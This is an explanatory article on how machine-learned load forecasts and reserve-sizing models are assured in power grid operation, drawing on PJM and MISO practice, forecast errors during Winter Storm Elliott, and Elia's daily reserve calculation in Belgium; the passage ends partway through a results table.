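# Assurance for machine-learned forecasts and controllers in power grid operation

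## How grid operators use forecasts, and what an assurance case is

An electric grid is a network of generators, power lines and consumers in which supply has to match demand from one second to the next. The system operator is the organisation that maintains this balance and keeps the flow on each line within its limit. Large power stations need hours to start, so the operator uses a forecast to decide today which of them will run tomorrow. Machine learning now produces many of these forecasts, and researchers are testing learned controllers that would adjust the grid themselves. Assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that such a system is safe enough to rely on for a particular job. Accuracy is only part of the evidence, because a forecast can be accurate in most hours and badly wrong in the few when the operator has little reserve capacity left to make up for the error.

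### Balance, net load and reserves

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. When consumers draw more power than generators supply, the difference comes from the energy of the generators' rotation. The generators slow down, and the frequency of the current (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls. Small dips are harmless, but after a large one, protective equipment disconnects generators or customers, and one disconnection can set off others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's reliability standards, therefore limits each operator's imbalance and allows operators to exceed the limit for no more than 30 minutes at a time (Smith and Kimmel, *System Operations Report*, 2026). Smith and Kimmel are engineers at PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states between New Jersey and Illinois.

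Operators cannot control how much wind and sunlight is available, so they plan around net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. If demand is 110 GW (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor) and wind and solar supply 10 GW, other resources must supply 100 GW. Errors in forecasting demand, wind or solar output can all make the net load forecast wrong. Unexpectedly high demand and unexpectedly weak wind both push net load above the forecast.

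Grid operators build the schedule in steps. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, starts with hourly forecasts up to seven days ahead, according to MISO's *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026). A day-ahead market then matches buyers' bids with generators' offers for each hour of the next day. Between that market and real time, MISO runs further rounds of commitment, in which it uses a newer forecast to decide which generators to start. During the day it sets generators' output every five minutes, and an automatic signal corrects the remaining difference between supply and demand every four seconds. PJM uses its load forecast at the commitment step but not in its day-ahead market, because that market clears on the demand that buyers bid, as PJM (2023) explains in a training presentation.

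Since no schedule is exact, operators also hold reserve, which is capacity that can raise or lower supply when actual conditions differ from the plan. MISO buys separate reserves for different timescales. Regulation reserve handles deviations over four seconds to five minutes, ramp capability handles those over 10 to 30 minutes, and short-term reserve handles those over 30 minutes to three hours. A separate contingency reserve covers the sudden loss of the largest generating unit. It helps meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component, such as a generator, line or transformer.

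Reserve has to be fast enough and in the right place, as well as large enough. On the evening of 29 June 2026, PJM approved five "shortage cases" (dispatch solutions that fall short of the reserve requirement) within about 20 minutes. Smith and Kimmel attribute them to a binding network constraint and to solar output that dropped faster than steam plants could ramp up.

### Following one error through the system

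Suppose an operator forecasts a net load of 100 GW for 6 p.m. tomorrow. It commits enough generation to supply 100 GW and holds another 5 GW as upward reserve. The evening is hotter than expected, and net load reaches 108 GW. The forecast error, realised value minus forecast, is +8 GW. The reserve covers 5 GW of this, leaving 3 GW that nothing in the schedule can supply.

An ordinary mistake in the temperature forecast can cause such an error. On hot days, PJM's demand rises by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, based on its data for 2021 and 2022, so a temperature forecast three degrees too low would account for 7.8 GW by itself. At MISO, a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can cause up to 2,000 MW of error in the load forecast, according to MISO (2024).

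The operator's options for covering the missing 3 GW depend mostly on when it notices the shortfall. At noon it can still start gas turbines and arrange imports from neighbouring grids. At a quarter to six it can only use measures that work within minutes, such as running generators at their emergency maximum, borrowing reserve from neighbours and calling on demand response, which pays customers to cut their consumption in an emergency. PJM expected to have about 7.8 GW of contracted demand response for the summer of 2026, according to the seasonal outlook that PA Environment Daily (2026) reproduced. That would cover the gap if customers responded in time and in the right places. During the heat wave of July 2026, PJM also had approval to curtail data centres and other large loads "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). If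 these measures fall short, the operator disconnects ordinary customers, usually district by district in rotation.

The figure of 3 GW is also optimistic. Suppose 1.5 GW of the reserve is contingency reserve for the largest unit. If the operator uses it to cover a forecast error, the grid can no longer withstand the failure of that unit, as the N-1 criterion requires. If the operator keeps it back, they must find 4.5 GW elsewhere. An error of −8 GW would be a much milder problem, because too many plants would be running, at some expense, and the operator would have to turn some of them down.

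### How PJM and MISO make their load forecasts

Neither operator relies on a single model. In 2023, PJM described eight models behind its hourly forecast, which reaches seven days ahead. Four are neural networks, statistical models with many adjustable weights that engineers fit to past load and weather. One of these uses temperature, another uses an index that includes humidity, and the other two are meant for sudden changes in the weather. Two more models are pattern-matching algorithms that search the records for similar days. The last two average several forecasts and give the most weight to the best. The weather input is also a weighted average, drawn from three vendors. Dispatchers then modify the forecast throughout their shift, based on "experience and judgement" (PJM, 2020).

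After Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM commissioned an independent review of its short-term forecasting. Its *Operations Road Map* (2024) includes plans to evaluate probabilistic methods and to buy additional reserve when an assessment of the day's risks shows it is needed. Human judgement will probably remain part of the process. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), says AI could fine-tune forecasting, among other tasks, but rules out a grid that runs itself and thinks operators' own judgement matters more now than it used to.

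MISO's load forecast combines a neural network with linear regression, and staff can adjust the result by hand. For the next day, MISO also uses forecasts from two outside vendors, which it collects at 2 p.m. (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026, *LAF-Net*). *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) lists more recent additions, including a tool that finds similar past days and software that automatically switches to another source when a vendor's wind or solar forecast is missing, unstable or poor. This switching has in some cases avoided about 350 MW of error.

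MISO also uses machine learning to decide how much reserve to hold. A model labels each hour of the next day as low, medium or high in uncertainty, and a high label raises the short-term reserve requirement from a normal level to a high one. MISO calculates both levels from past errors and updates them each season. It first applied the method to the peak hour in January 2024 and extended it to all hours in March 2026. The wider coverage affects days like 16 March 2026, when the model rated the peak hour medium and nine other hours high, and MISO treated the whole day as high.

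This design limits the harm a bad label can do, since the model only chooses between levels that MISO has already calculated. The model can still choose the wrong level, and MISO considers that its risk predictor needs improvement after six incorrect predictions in the autumn of 2025, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* (2026).

### Measures of a forecast

A point forecast is a single number, such as 100 GW for six o'clock. The usual score for a series of them is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For n hours with realised values y and forecasts f,

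MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |y − f| / y.

The hour in the example has an error of 8/108, or 7.4%. If the operator's error is 1% in each of 99 other hours, the MAPE over all 100 is 1.06%, so the hour that exhausted the reserve raises the score by only 0.06 percentage points.

PJM publishes the average error of its load forecasts every month. In July 2026 it was 1.60% over all hours and 1.77% at the daily peaks (Smoker and Kimmel 2026, *System Operations Report*). The June figures were 1.63% and 2.09%. PJM's *Load Forecasting* gives a target of staying within 3% of actual use, which PJM missed at the peak hour on eight days in June. The worst under-forecast was 6.00% and the worst over-forecast was 7.47%. Because dispatchers revise the forecasts, these figures reflect the work of both models and people, and are weak evidence of how the models would perform alone.

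MAPE also ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. In March 2025 the forecasts of MISO's two vendors had a MAPE of only about 2.4% at the daily peak. Jiang and colleagues found that the average size of the errors was about 1,800 MW and the average under-forecast 1,700 MW or more, so nearly all the error was under-forecasting, the dangerous direction. Their own neural network, which weights the two vendors' forecasts hour by hour and adds a correction, cut the MAPE at the peak to 1.43% and the average under-forecast to 38 MW. It also did well in an eight-week summer test. But it produces only point forecasts, so an operator could not derive a reserve requirement from its output, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it may do worse in unfamiliar weather.

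The operator needs an estimate of how far off the forecast might be. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. If the 95% quantile of net load is 104 GW, the chance of exceeding 104 GW should be 5%. MISO bases the uncertainty part of its ramp requirement on quantiles of past errors, using the 95th percentile at the normal level and the 97th at the high level. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. If the 5% quantile is 96 GW and the 95% quantile is 104 GW, then 96 to 104 GW is a 90% prediction interval.

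Coverage is the share of realised values that fall inside their intervals. If the values for 176 of 200 hours do so, coverage is 88%, slightly below the 90% target. Coverage comes closer than MAPE to what a reserve decision needs, but it ignores the size and timing of misses. A net load of 104.1 GW and one of 108 GW each count as one miss, and coverage is the same whether the misses were scattered over the year or fell in one week. Timing matters because forecast methods that are accurate on average can perform poorly in extreme events such as Elliott, as EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* notes.

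### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasons for relying on a system in a form that an outsider can check and dispute. The table lists its five parts, with a brief example for a forecast used to set reserves. The 99% is only an illustration. Choosing the figure means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and in some places the law sets it.

| Part | What it is | Sketch for a forecast that sets reserves |
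|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement to establish | Upward reserve covers the net-load error in at least 99% of hours, and the operator can manage the other hours without disconnecting customers |
| Context | The setting in which the claim should hold | One grid, forecasts for the next day, stated ranges of temperature, wind and solar capacity, trained staff on shift |
| Argument | The reasoning that joins evidence to claim | The reserve suffices on ordinary days and also in heat, cold and high wind; staff notice when the model stops fitting; emergency measures can absorb the misses |
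| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | Errors on data kept out of training, sorted by weather; replays of past storms; monitoring logs; control-room drills |
| Assumptions | Conditions the argument depends on but does not prove | Weather data arrive on time, committed plants start, and the coming year resembles the test record |

The top claim needs its second half because 99% of a year leaves out about 88 hours. If those hours all fell in a single cold week, the 99% figure would still be true, but customers would lose power. The argument has to treat extreme weather separately for the same reason.

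Evidence about extremes is also the hardest to collect. To claim 99% coverage with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 independent hours without a miss, because a forecast with exactly 99% coverage would have only about a 5% chance of getting through that many. Ordinary operation provides plenty of hours, but the hours of a storm are not independent. One wrong temperature forecast can cause misses in all of them, so a three-day storm is closer to one observation than to 72. A few winters of data therefore cannot support a 99% claim about storms by counting misses alone, and that part of the assurance case has to rely on replays, wider margins and whatever the operator can do after a miss.

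### Three degrees of reliance

How much an assurance case must prove depends on how the model's output is used. Strauss (2025), in *From forecasts to decisions*, a talk to wind-power forecasters, illustrated this with a 2.5 GW drop in wind power between 22:45 and 01:00. A system can predict the drop. It can prescribe a response by advising the operator to request about 2.5 GW of reserve from 22:45. Or it can act by requesting the reserve from particular gas plants itself. Models in grid operation similarly range from forecasts that advise a person, to forecasts that feed an optimiser, to controllers that act.

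When a forecast advises a person who can reject it, the assurance case must show that the forecast is good enough to be useful, that it states its uncertainty accurately, and that staff do catch poor forecasts. People can easily assume the last of these without testing it. Marot, Bessa and colleagues, in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the grid engineers' association CIGRE, cite a warning from finance that heavy reliance on such tools can diminish human judgement. A dispatcher who has grown used to accepting good forecasts may fail to notice a bad one.

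PJM's five-minute load forecast goes mainly to an optimiser, which is software that finds the cheapest schedule satisfying a set of constraints. Given a forecast of 100 GW and a reserve requirement, the optimiser picks the cheapest plants that meet both and leaves the rest idle, including those that would have helped at 108 GW. It treats the forecast as exact, whereas a dispatcher might doubt it. The assurance case therefore has to cover the forecast and the optimiser together, with evidence that the resulting schedules remain adequate under realistic forecast errors. MISO's uncertainty labels serve as a recommendation for decisions about starting extra plants, but for short-term reserve a high label changes the requirement that the market software must meet. The second use may need stronger evidence than the first.

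A controller that acts leaves the least room for correction. Strauss listed ways in which the automatic request for reserve could fail: the training data may contain no drop of that size, one of the chosen plants may be down for maintenance, a cold spell may already have used up the reserves, or a human operator may intervene at the same moment. Only the first is a forecasting problem. A good average over past tests is weak evidence that no single command will overload a line, so the assurance case has to show either that the controller cannot issue such a command within a stated range of conditions, or that an independent check will stop it before it reaches the grid.

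## Winter Storm Elliott: small average errors, large errors on the critical days

Winter Storm Elliott reached the central United States on 21 December 2022 and covered most of the east by the 24th. The National Weather Service had flagged a high risk of severe cold a week before. Grid operators expected high demand but still forecast too little. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by staff of the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the continent's reliability organisation (NERC), compared 64 forecasts of peak demand with the outcome. Eight operators had made these forecasts for 23 and 24 December, one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The average error was 9.88%, while many operators normally aim for 3% or less.

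### Forecast and actual peaks

Published figures for PJM's peak on 23 December differ. A PJM spokesperson told S&P Global (2023) that demand had reached roughly 140,500 MW, 8% above a forecast of 127,000 MW. Those numbers are inconsistent, because the 13,500 MW gap is 9.6% of the peak. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), published three months later, gives a peak of 136,010 MW against a forecast of 126,968 MW. The 136,010 MW includes demand that customers cut at PJM's request. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, a talk critical of how PJM handled the storm, gives nearly the same peak, 136,199 MW. A peak of 140,500 MW would have been PJM's fourth-highest in winter, but Sotkiewicz points out that the day was not among the top ten.

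Based on the settled figures, PJM's forecast was too low by 6.6% of actual demand on the 23rd and 7.2% on the 24th. The 8% and 9% PJM first reported may refer to the peak hour and to earlier versions of the forecast. Sotkiewicz lists successive versions, and those from the day before were 7.6% to 9.3% too low for the evening peak on the 23rd and mostly about 8.5% too low for the morning peak on the 24th.

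The table compares PJM with three other operators, using figures from S&P Global. SPP is the Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central plains, and ERCOT is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas. At level 1 of an energy emergency, all available resources are in use or soon will be. At level 2, the operator calls on measures such as demand response. At level 3, it is disconnecting customers or is about to do so.

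| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP, 22 December | – | 47,157 | about 9% | Winter record; level 1 emergencies the next day |
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% | Higher demand still the next day |
| ERCOT, 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | about 4% | Winter record |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% | Level 2 emergency for three hours |
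| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% | Level 2 emergency from 17:30; 58 shortage cases |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% | Level 2 emergency from 04:20; 125 shortage cases |

(The errors at ERCOT on the 22nd and at MISO happen to be the same size, 5,883 MW.)

PJM, MISO and SPP did not have to disconnect any customers, but six utilities to their south and east disconnected more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, the largest deliberate disconnection on record in the eastern grid. Some of the six had been relying on imports. At 16:29 on the 23rd, PJM stopped sending 400 MW to the joint system of Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities. The joint system borrowed the same amount from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), but TVA soon needed the power back, and the joint system began disconnecting customers at 17:58.

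### Forecast error and generator failures

The 9,000 MW forecast error alone would not have caused an emergency at PJM. PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity against a forecast peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. If every plant had run as planned, the error would have reduced that margin to 22,000 MW. But forced outages rose from about 13,400 MW at 5 a.m. to 33,000 MW at 6 p.m., which used up nearly 20,000 MW more and left about 2,000 MW for reserve and exports. On this rough count, plant failures accounted for two-thirds of the lost margin and the load forecast for one-third.

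By 7 a.m. the next day, outages had passed 46,000 MW, about 24% of the fleet. PJM had scheduled extra reserve because bitter cold usually disables 5% to 10% of the fleet. Its planned capacity was also a forecast, based on what plant owners reported, and it had a larger error than the load forecast. The owners gave less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the outages.

The emergency measures also fell short. PJM called on 4,336 MW of demand response on the evening of the 23rd and got about 1,100 MW. The next morning it expected 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW. An assurance case that relies on such measures to make up for a bad forecast needs evidence of how much they deliver in a storm.

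The low load forecast did leave PJM less time to prepare. By the evening of the 23rd, it was too late to start about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants, and another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice. With a higher forecast a few days earlier, PJM might have brought in some of this capacity. Even at 17:45, shortly before the peak, the forecast for 18:00 was 4.25% too low.

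Demand then stayed high overnight. The lowest demand on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years. PJM normally pumps water uphill at its storage plants overnight, when demand is usually low, but it had no power to spare, and the plants had very little water left for the morning. Measuring forecast error only at the daily peak misses this high overnight demand.

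### Two days in a monthly average

PJM's average error for December 2022 was 2.08% over all hours and 2.20% at the daily peaks (Chen, 2023, PJM *System Operations Report*). Both are within PJM's 3% target, and the peak error was only 0.11 percentage points higher than in June 2026.

PJM's slides do not define the average. If the peak figure is the mean of 31 daily errors, ignoring their sign, the errors total 31 × 2.20 = 68.2 percentage points. The two storm days contribute 6.6 + 7.2 = 13.8 points, leaving 54.4 points over the other 29 days, or about 1.9% a day. So the storm raised the monthly average by about 0.3 points, and it would raise a yearly average by less than 0.03. (If the storm-day errors were 8% and 9%, the other days would average 1.8%.)

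FERC and NERC found that PJM's peak error exceeded 3% on only one day from 1 to 23 December. That day must have been the 23rd, so anyone checking the forecast's record on the evening of the 22nd would have seen three weeks without an error above 3%, and no sign of the large error to come.

### Why the forecasts were too low

PJM's main explanation is that its models had no comparable days to learn from. It had trained them on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold of 23 and 24 December was outside the range of that data. In some areas the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours, while the previous PJM record was a 22°F drop in 2014. MISO likewise found no December day in its historical data with temperatures close to those it expected on the 23rd.

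Extrapolating to such days is risky because demand rises more steeply in severe cold. Homes with heat pumps then have to use electric resistance heating, and their hourly demand can be four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F. A model trained on mild winters has little data from such cold days. ISO New England forecast its peak almost exactly, and suggested that temperatures closer to normal and its customers' lower reliance on electric heating had helped.

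However, PJM lacked comparable days partly because of the data it chose. All ten winter peaks on Sotkiewicz's list occurred before mid-2019, so a three-year training window excluded them all. Sotkiewicz singles out 30 January 2014, a similarly cold day when demand reached 136,437 MW, within 500 MW of the Elliott peak. A short window can be defended because rooftop solar, data centres and new appliances change how demand responds to temperature and can make old data misleading. A longer record would have included days this cold, but probably not cold that arrived so quickly or at Christmas.

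Wrong weather inputs explain only some of the error. Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's vice president of system operations, told its board that the cold was more severe and arrived faster than the national weather models had forecast. Some operators later reran their load models with the actual temperatures, a check known as a backcast. FERC and NERC reported that the load forecasts were still wrong. A machine-learned weather model may add to the problem, because a record cold front would be outside its training data too.

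The holiday lowered the forecasts further. Demand usually falls around Christmas, and PJM had tended to overestimate holiday demand, so in recent years it had changed its procedures to correct for this. On 22 December, staff and dispatchers used their judgement to raise the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which removed about a fifth of the error. When demand ran below the forecast the following morning, staff attributed this to the holiday and assumed it would continue. They lowered their forecast for the 24th from a preliminary 124,000 MW to 121,723 MW, which increased the error and left the forecast over 9,000 MW too low.

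ERCOT also had a software problem. On 6 December it began using an upgrade to its main forecasting system, made by Itron. The upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice, which ERCOT discovered in the days before the storm. Itron denies that its software was at fault, and says ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly and so used other forecasts during Elliott. If so, the upgrade worsened the forecasts mainly by forcing ERCOT to use a backup. The backup models, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider, and Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, concluded that they had larger errors than working Itron models would have had.

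Past accuracy is weak evidence of how a recently changed system will perform, and the backup needs testing too. Faults in shared software could also affect several operators at once. Itron's products, for example, forecast about 65% of the peak load of the nine North American grid operators.

### Can rare days be scored?

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both FERC and the Texas utility commission, told S&P Global that average error is a "wholly inappropriate" way to judge these forecasts. She thinks they should be judged by their misses and the size of those misses. She also thinks the industry needs accuracy standards, which it doesn't have.

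The best objection to scoring models on extreme days is that there are too few such days for a reliable score. If a model's errors on severely cold days have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a decade has five such days from separate storms, the average error over those days has a standard error of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. Two models whose true averages differ by 2 points would be hard to tell apart, and the operator will probably have retrained both several times during the decade.

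It is fairer to pick test days by what the operator knew beforehand, such as a holiday or a forecast of severe cold. If a tester picks the days when demand turned out highest, a forecast that is always too high will score well. FERC and NERC report that Santee Cooper and the Louisville and Kentucky system, which both added an allowance for forecast error, had the smallest errors on 24 December. Most forecasts were low that day, so almost any upward adjustment would have helped, and their small errors are weak evidence that the allowances were the right size.

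Silverstein's objection seems right about safety, since PJM's average error of 2.20% was almost no guide to whether it held enough capacity for the 23rd. But an average over a handful of storms would be too uncertain to replace it. It is better to report large errors individually, in megawatts, alongside the reserve available at the time.

### Stress tests and unequal costs

In a stress test, an operator assumes a severe situation and checks whether its plan would cope, without needing to know how often the situation occurs. Before the winter of 2022–23, PJM tested its plan against a peak demand of 143,782 MW, which it estimated had a 10% chance of being exceeded. It also assumed 16.5 GW of generator outages, the loss of another 6.2 GW through a single gas or electric failure, and 6.1 GW less from wind and solar. Under these assumptions, PJM still had 9,318 MW to spare.

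The assumed demand was nearly 8,000 MW above the highest PJM met during Elliott, but the assumed losses were far too small. They totaled 28,800 MW, while forced outages in the storm exceeded 46,000 MW. TVA's test also allowed for too few outages. Its extreme case included only 2,800 MW of unplanned outages and left TVA 1,284 MW short, which it expected to cover by reducing customers' demand. TVA lost nearly 6,000 MW in the early hours of the 23rd.

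A useful test of a learned load forecast would therefore include the rest of the system. The tester would leave the storm out of the training data, feed the model the weather forecasts available at the time, and build a schedule from the result. The tester would then check whether that schedule could meet the storm's actual demand, given the actual outages and neighbours who had no power to sell.

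Average error also ignores direction, although forecasting too little usually costs far more than forecasting too much. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global that an overestimate may commit plants that nobody needs, while an underestimate passes up plants that take a long time to start. Suppose each megawatt of shortfall costs c<sub>u</sub> and each megawatt of surplus costs c<sub>o</sub>. If demand will exceed the plan with probability p, one more megawatt saves p × c<sub>u</sub> on average and wastes (1 − p) × c<sub>o</sub>. It is worth adding capacity until the two are equal, which happens when

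1 − p = c<sub>u</sub> / (c<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>o</sub>).

If a shortfall costs 19 times as much as a surplus, the operator should plan for the 95% quantile of demand.

Grid operators often allow for this informally by forecasting high. ERCOT describes its approach as conservative and says its day-ahead forecast is usually above actual demand. A safety margin hidden inside the forecast is harder to check than a separate, stated reserve added to an unbiased forecast. The formula also depends on a good estimate of the quantile. If the data contain only mild winters, the estimated 95% quantile will probably be too low for a storm like Elliott, whatever the ratio of costs.

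### Changes since the storm

FERC and NERC recommended that operators assess risk several days ahead of extreme cold, allowing for uncertainty in demand, fuel supply and neighbouring grids. They also asked operators to consider committing plants before the cold arrives and paying the plants' costs even if they never run.

*Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* lists several changes that PJM had made by December 2023. PJM had set up a process for adjusting the load forecast when extreme weather makes a large error more likely, and had revised the conditions for holding extra reserve. Forecasters could also consult PJM's long-term planning model, which draws on a longer history and so addresses the gap Sotkiewicz had pointed to. A tool for committing plants several days ahead was still in development. ERCOT said it had fixed the double counting and would look for another supplier of backup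 forecasts.

The next severe cold came in January 2024, and the bulk power system got through it without major incidents, according to the American Public Power Association. PA Environment Daily (2024) reported that PJM's forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of the level during Elliott. This is good evidence that the power plants and their gas supply held up better, but much weaker evidence about the load forecast. With so many more plants running, PJM might have absorbed another 9,000 MW error without an emergency.

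## Belgium: sizing reserves with a learned model under a 99% legal rule

PJM used its own judgement to schedule extra reserve before Elliott, whereas European Union law sets a minimum. Article 157 of the system operation guideline, an EU regulation from 2017, covers the reserves that bring supply and demand back into balance within minutes. It requires operators to hold enough upward reserve to cover shortages at least 99% of the time, and enough downward reserve to do the same for surpluses. Elia, which operates the Belgian grid, calculates its reserve every day with a method that includes machine learning, and has published the method in detail, including the software settings.

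### What the 99% rule leaves open

A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so 1% is about 350 of them, or 88 hours. The rule allows shortages to exceed the reserve for that long each year, and surpluses for just as long. Like any coverage target, it doesn't limit the size or timing of the misses, so a single four-day storm could account for all 350 quarter-hours.

Operators check compliance against past imbalances, using at least one full year that ended no more than six months earlier. A reserve that passes would have been large enough 99% of the time over that whole period, though perhaps less often in its windiest weeks. The 99% rule applies only to marginal coverage, which is averaged over all situations, and not to conditional coverage, which is measured within one kind of situation, such as high wind.

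Article 157 also requires the reserve to be at least as large as the "dimensioning incident", the largest sudden loss the operator expects, such as the failure of its biggest power plant. Operators must use a probabilistic method and have an escalation procedure for times when they cannot obtain enough reserve.

Some operators aim higher than 99%. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* (2026), from ACER, the agency that coordinates the EU's energy regulators, explains why the Nordic region chose 99.5% for its regional calculation. It reports that levels of 99% or less "consistently threaten operational security limits" there. The Nordic calculation lets imbalances in neighbouring areas cancel out, so this doesn't show that 99% is too low for Belgium. But it is a good reason not to assume that 99% is safe just because the law allows it.

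### From a yearly figure to a daily one

Until 2019, Elia set its upward reserve once a year. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) gives the 2018 requirement as 1,190 MW in every hour. To set the reserve each year, Elia took past imbalances, scaled up the wind and solar errors to match expected capacity, added simulated plant failures and chose a reserve that would cover 99.9% of the results. A fixed reserve can be too small on windy days and is too large on calm ones, because wind output cannot fall far below a forecast that is already near zero.

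Another reason to change, given in Elia's *Dynamic dimensioning of the FRR needs* (2017), was that a few extreme imbalances in one unrepresentative week could raise the fixed reserve for an entire year. With daily sizing, that week affects only the reserves for days that resemble it. This saves money, but safety then depends on the model identifying those days correctly.

Elia's *Public consultation on the LFC block operational agreement and the LFC means* (2019) introduced daily sizing for manually activated reserve, which Elia planned to begin in 2020. An LFC block is an area responsible for its own balance. Detailed rules appear in the *LFC block operational agreement* (Elia, 2024), issued on 18 December 2024 as a proposal to CREG, the Belgian energy regulator. It proposed changes to emergency measures but not to the sizing method. The latest approval it records is from July 2023.

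### From predicted conditions to a reserve requirement

Elia runs the calculation before 7 a.m. for every quarter-hour of the next day.

1. Each month, Elia assembles two years of quarter-hourly imbalances, about 70,000 records. These are the imbalances that remain after power companies have tried to balance their own plants and customers. Elia removes periods with large plant failures, which it treats separately, and periods with exceptional events or faulty data.
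2. It matches each record with eight conditions as forecast the day before: onshore wind, offshore wind, solar output, demand, the rates of change of solar output and demand, temperature, and time of day. It then subtracts each condition's average and divides by its standard deviation. Otherwise wind, in thousands of megawatts, would outweigh temperature, in tens of degrees.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the records into 15 clusters, choosing them to make the squared distances between the records and the centres of their clusters as small as possible. Each quarter-hour of tomorrow's forecast belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.
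4. A nearest-neighbour algorithm separately finds the 3,500 records whose conditions are closest to the forecast.
5. Elia pools the cluster with the 3,500 neighbours, counting any record that appears in both twice, and smooths the pooled imbalances into a probability distribution.
6. It combines this distribution with another one for plant failures.
7. It splits the result into shortages and surpluses and reads off the 99th percentile of each. The highest value in each four-hour block applies to the whole block.

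Using two algorithms makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the forecast, according to Elia's explanatory note to an earlier version of the rules (2024). With clusters alone, a slightly windier forecast could move a quarter-hour into a different cluster and change its reserve abruptly.

Two years of data contain too few plant failures to give a reliable distribution, so Elia calculates one from standard failure rates. A nuclear unit, for instance, fails 1.6 times a year on average, and Elia assumes that each failure removes the unit's full available capacity for eight hours. Elia therefore treats the unit as failed about 0.15% of the time (1.6 × 8 / 8,760). If the unit is down for planned maintenance the next day, Elia leaves it out of the calculation.

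The operation that combines the two distributions is a convolution. For every possible total shortage z,

P(total = z) = Σ P(forecast part = x) × P(outage part = z − x),

where the sum runs over all values of x. As a simplified example, suppose forecast errors cause no shortage 90% of the time, a 300 MW shortage 9% of the time and a 600 MW shortage 1% of the time. A 1,000 MW plant is in failure 0.5% of the time. The total shortage is then 300 MW or less 98.5% of the time and 600 MW or less 99.5% of the time. The 99th percentile is 600 MW. At a target of 99.9%, the reserve would have to be 1,000 MW.

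Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if forecast errors and plant failures are independent. Elia also assumes that plants fail independently of each other and at a constant rate. None of these assumptions held during Elliott, when the same cold raised demand above the forecast and disabled 24% of PJM's fleet. Belgium's climate and plants differ from PJM's, but a calculation with these assumptions will assign almost no probability to such an event in any country.

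### Why Elia did not choose a neural network

Elia considered training a neural network to estimate the required quantile directly. De Vos and colleagues judged this less suitable for Belgium because the convolution requires the whole distribution of forecast errors, which the pooled records provide. In the example, the 99% quantile is 300 MW for forecast errors and zero for plant failures. Adding the two quantiles gives 300 MW, half the correct answer.

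Plant failures matter a great deal in Belgium, where the largest nuclear units each produced about 1 GW and peak demand was 13 GW. A single failure matters less in a bigger system such as Germany's, where De Vos and colleagues consider neural networks promising. They tested networks on Belgian forecast errors alone and found no advantage. The objection to neural networks applies to those that produce one quantile, and a network that estimated the full distribution would avoid it.

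For a narrower task, Elia did adopt a model that predicts a quantile. The model estimates how much automatically activated reserve Elia will need in each five-minute period. It uses gradient boosting, adding up the predictions of 400 small decision trees. Training penalises an estimate that is 1 MW too low 99 times as heavily as one that is 1 MW too high, which pushes the model towards the 99% quantile. Britain's system operator chose the same type of model for its Dynamic Reserve Setting project.

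Elia averages the five-minute estimates, so the riskiest periods get less automatic reserve than the model estimates for them. It then adjusts the average up or down according to how well the grid has stayed in balance over the past month and year. Manual reserve makes up the rest of the total requirement, so an error in this model's estimate changes the mix of reserves but not their total. If the estimate is too low, more of the reserve will be manual, which is slower.

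### The proof of concept

De Vos and colleagues compared the yearly method with three daily ones. One used k-means, another used nearest neighbours, and the third, called "outage-only", adjusted only for maintenance and the expected flow on Nemo Link, the power cable between Belgium and Britain. They trained the models on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016, and tested them on the following 12 months. They scaled the data to match the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020, and used a target of 99.9%.

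All the methods came close to the target on average, with coverage between 99.89% and 99.93%. Compared with the fixed upward reserve of 1,417 MW, the k-means method needed 52 MW less, nearest neighbours 64 MW less, and outage-only, the simplest method, 30 MW less. The two learned methods would save an estimated €2.5 million to €3 million a year, against costs of about €1 million. For comparison, Elia spent roughly €70 million on reserve in 2017.

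The test also checked conditional coverage. The table compares the fifth of periods in which the k-means reserve requirement was highest with the fifth in which it was lowest.

| Direction and method | Reserve, high risk | Coverage, high risk | Reserve, low risk | Coverage, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, fixed | 1,417 MW | 99.86% | 1,417 MW | 99.96% |
| Upward, k-means | 1,457 MW | 99.89% | 1,304 MW | 99.91% |
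| Downward, fixed | 1,251 MW | 99.87% | 1,251 MW | 99.97% |
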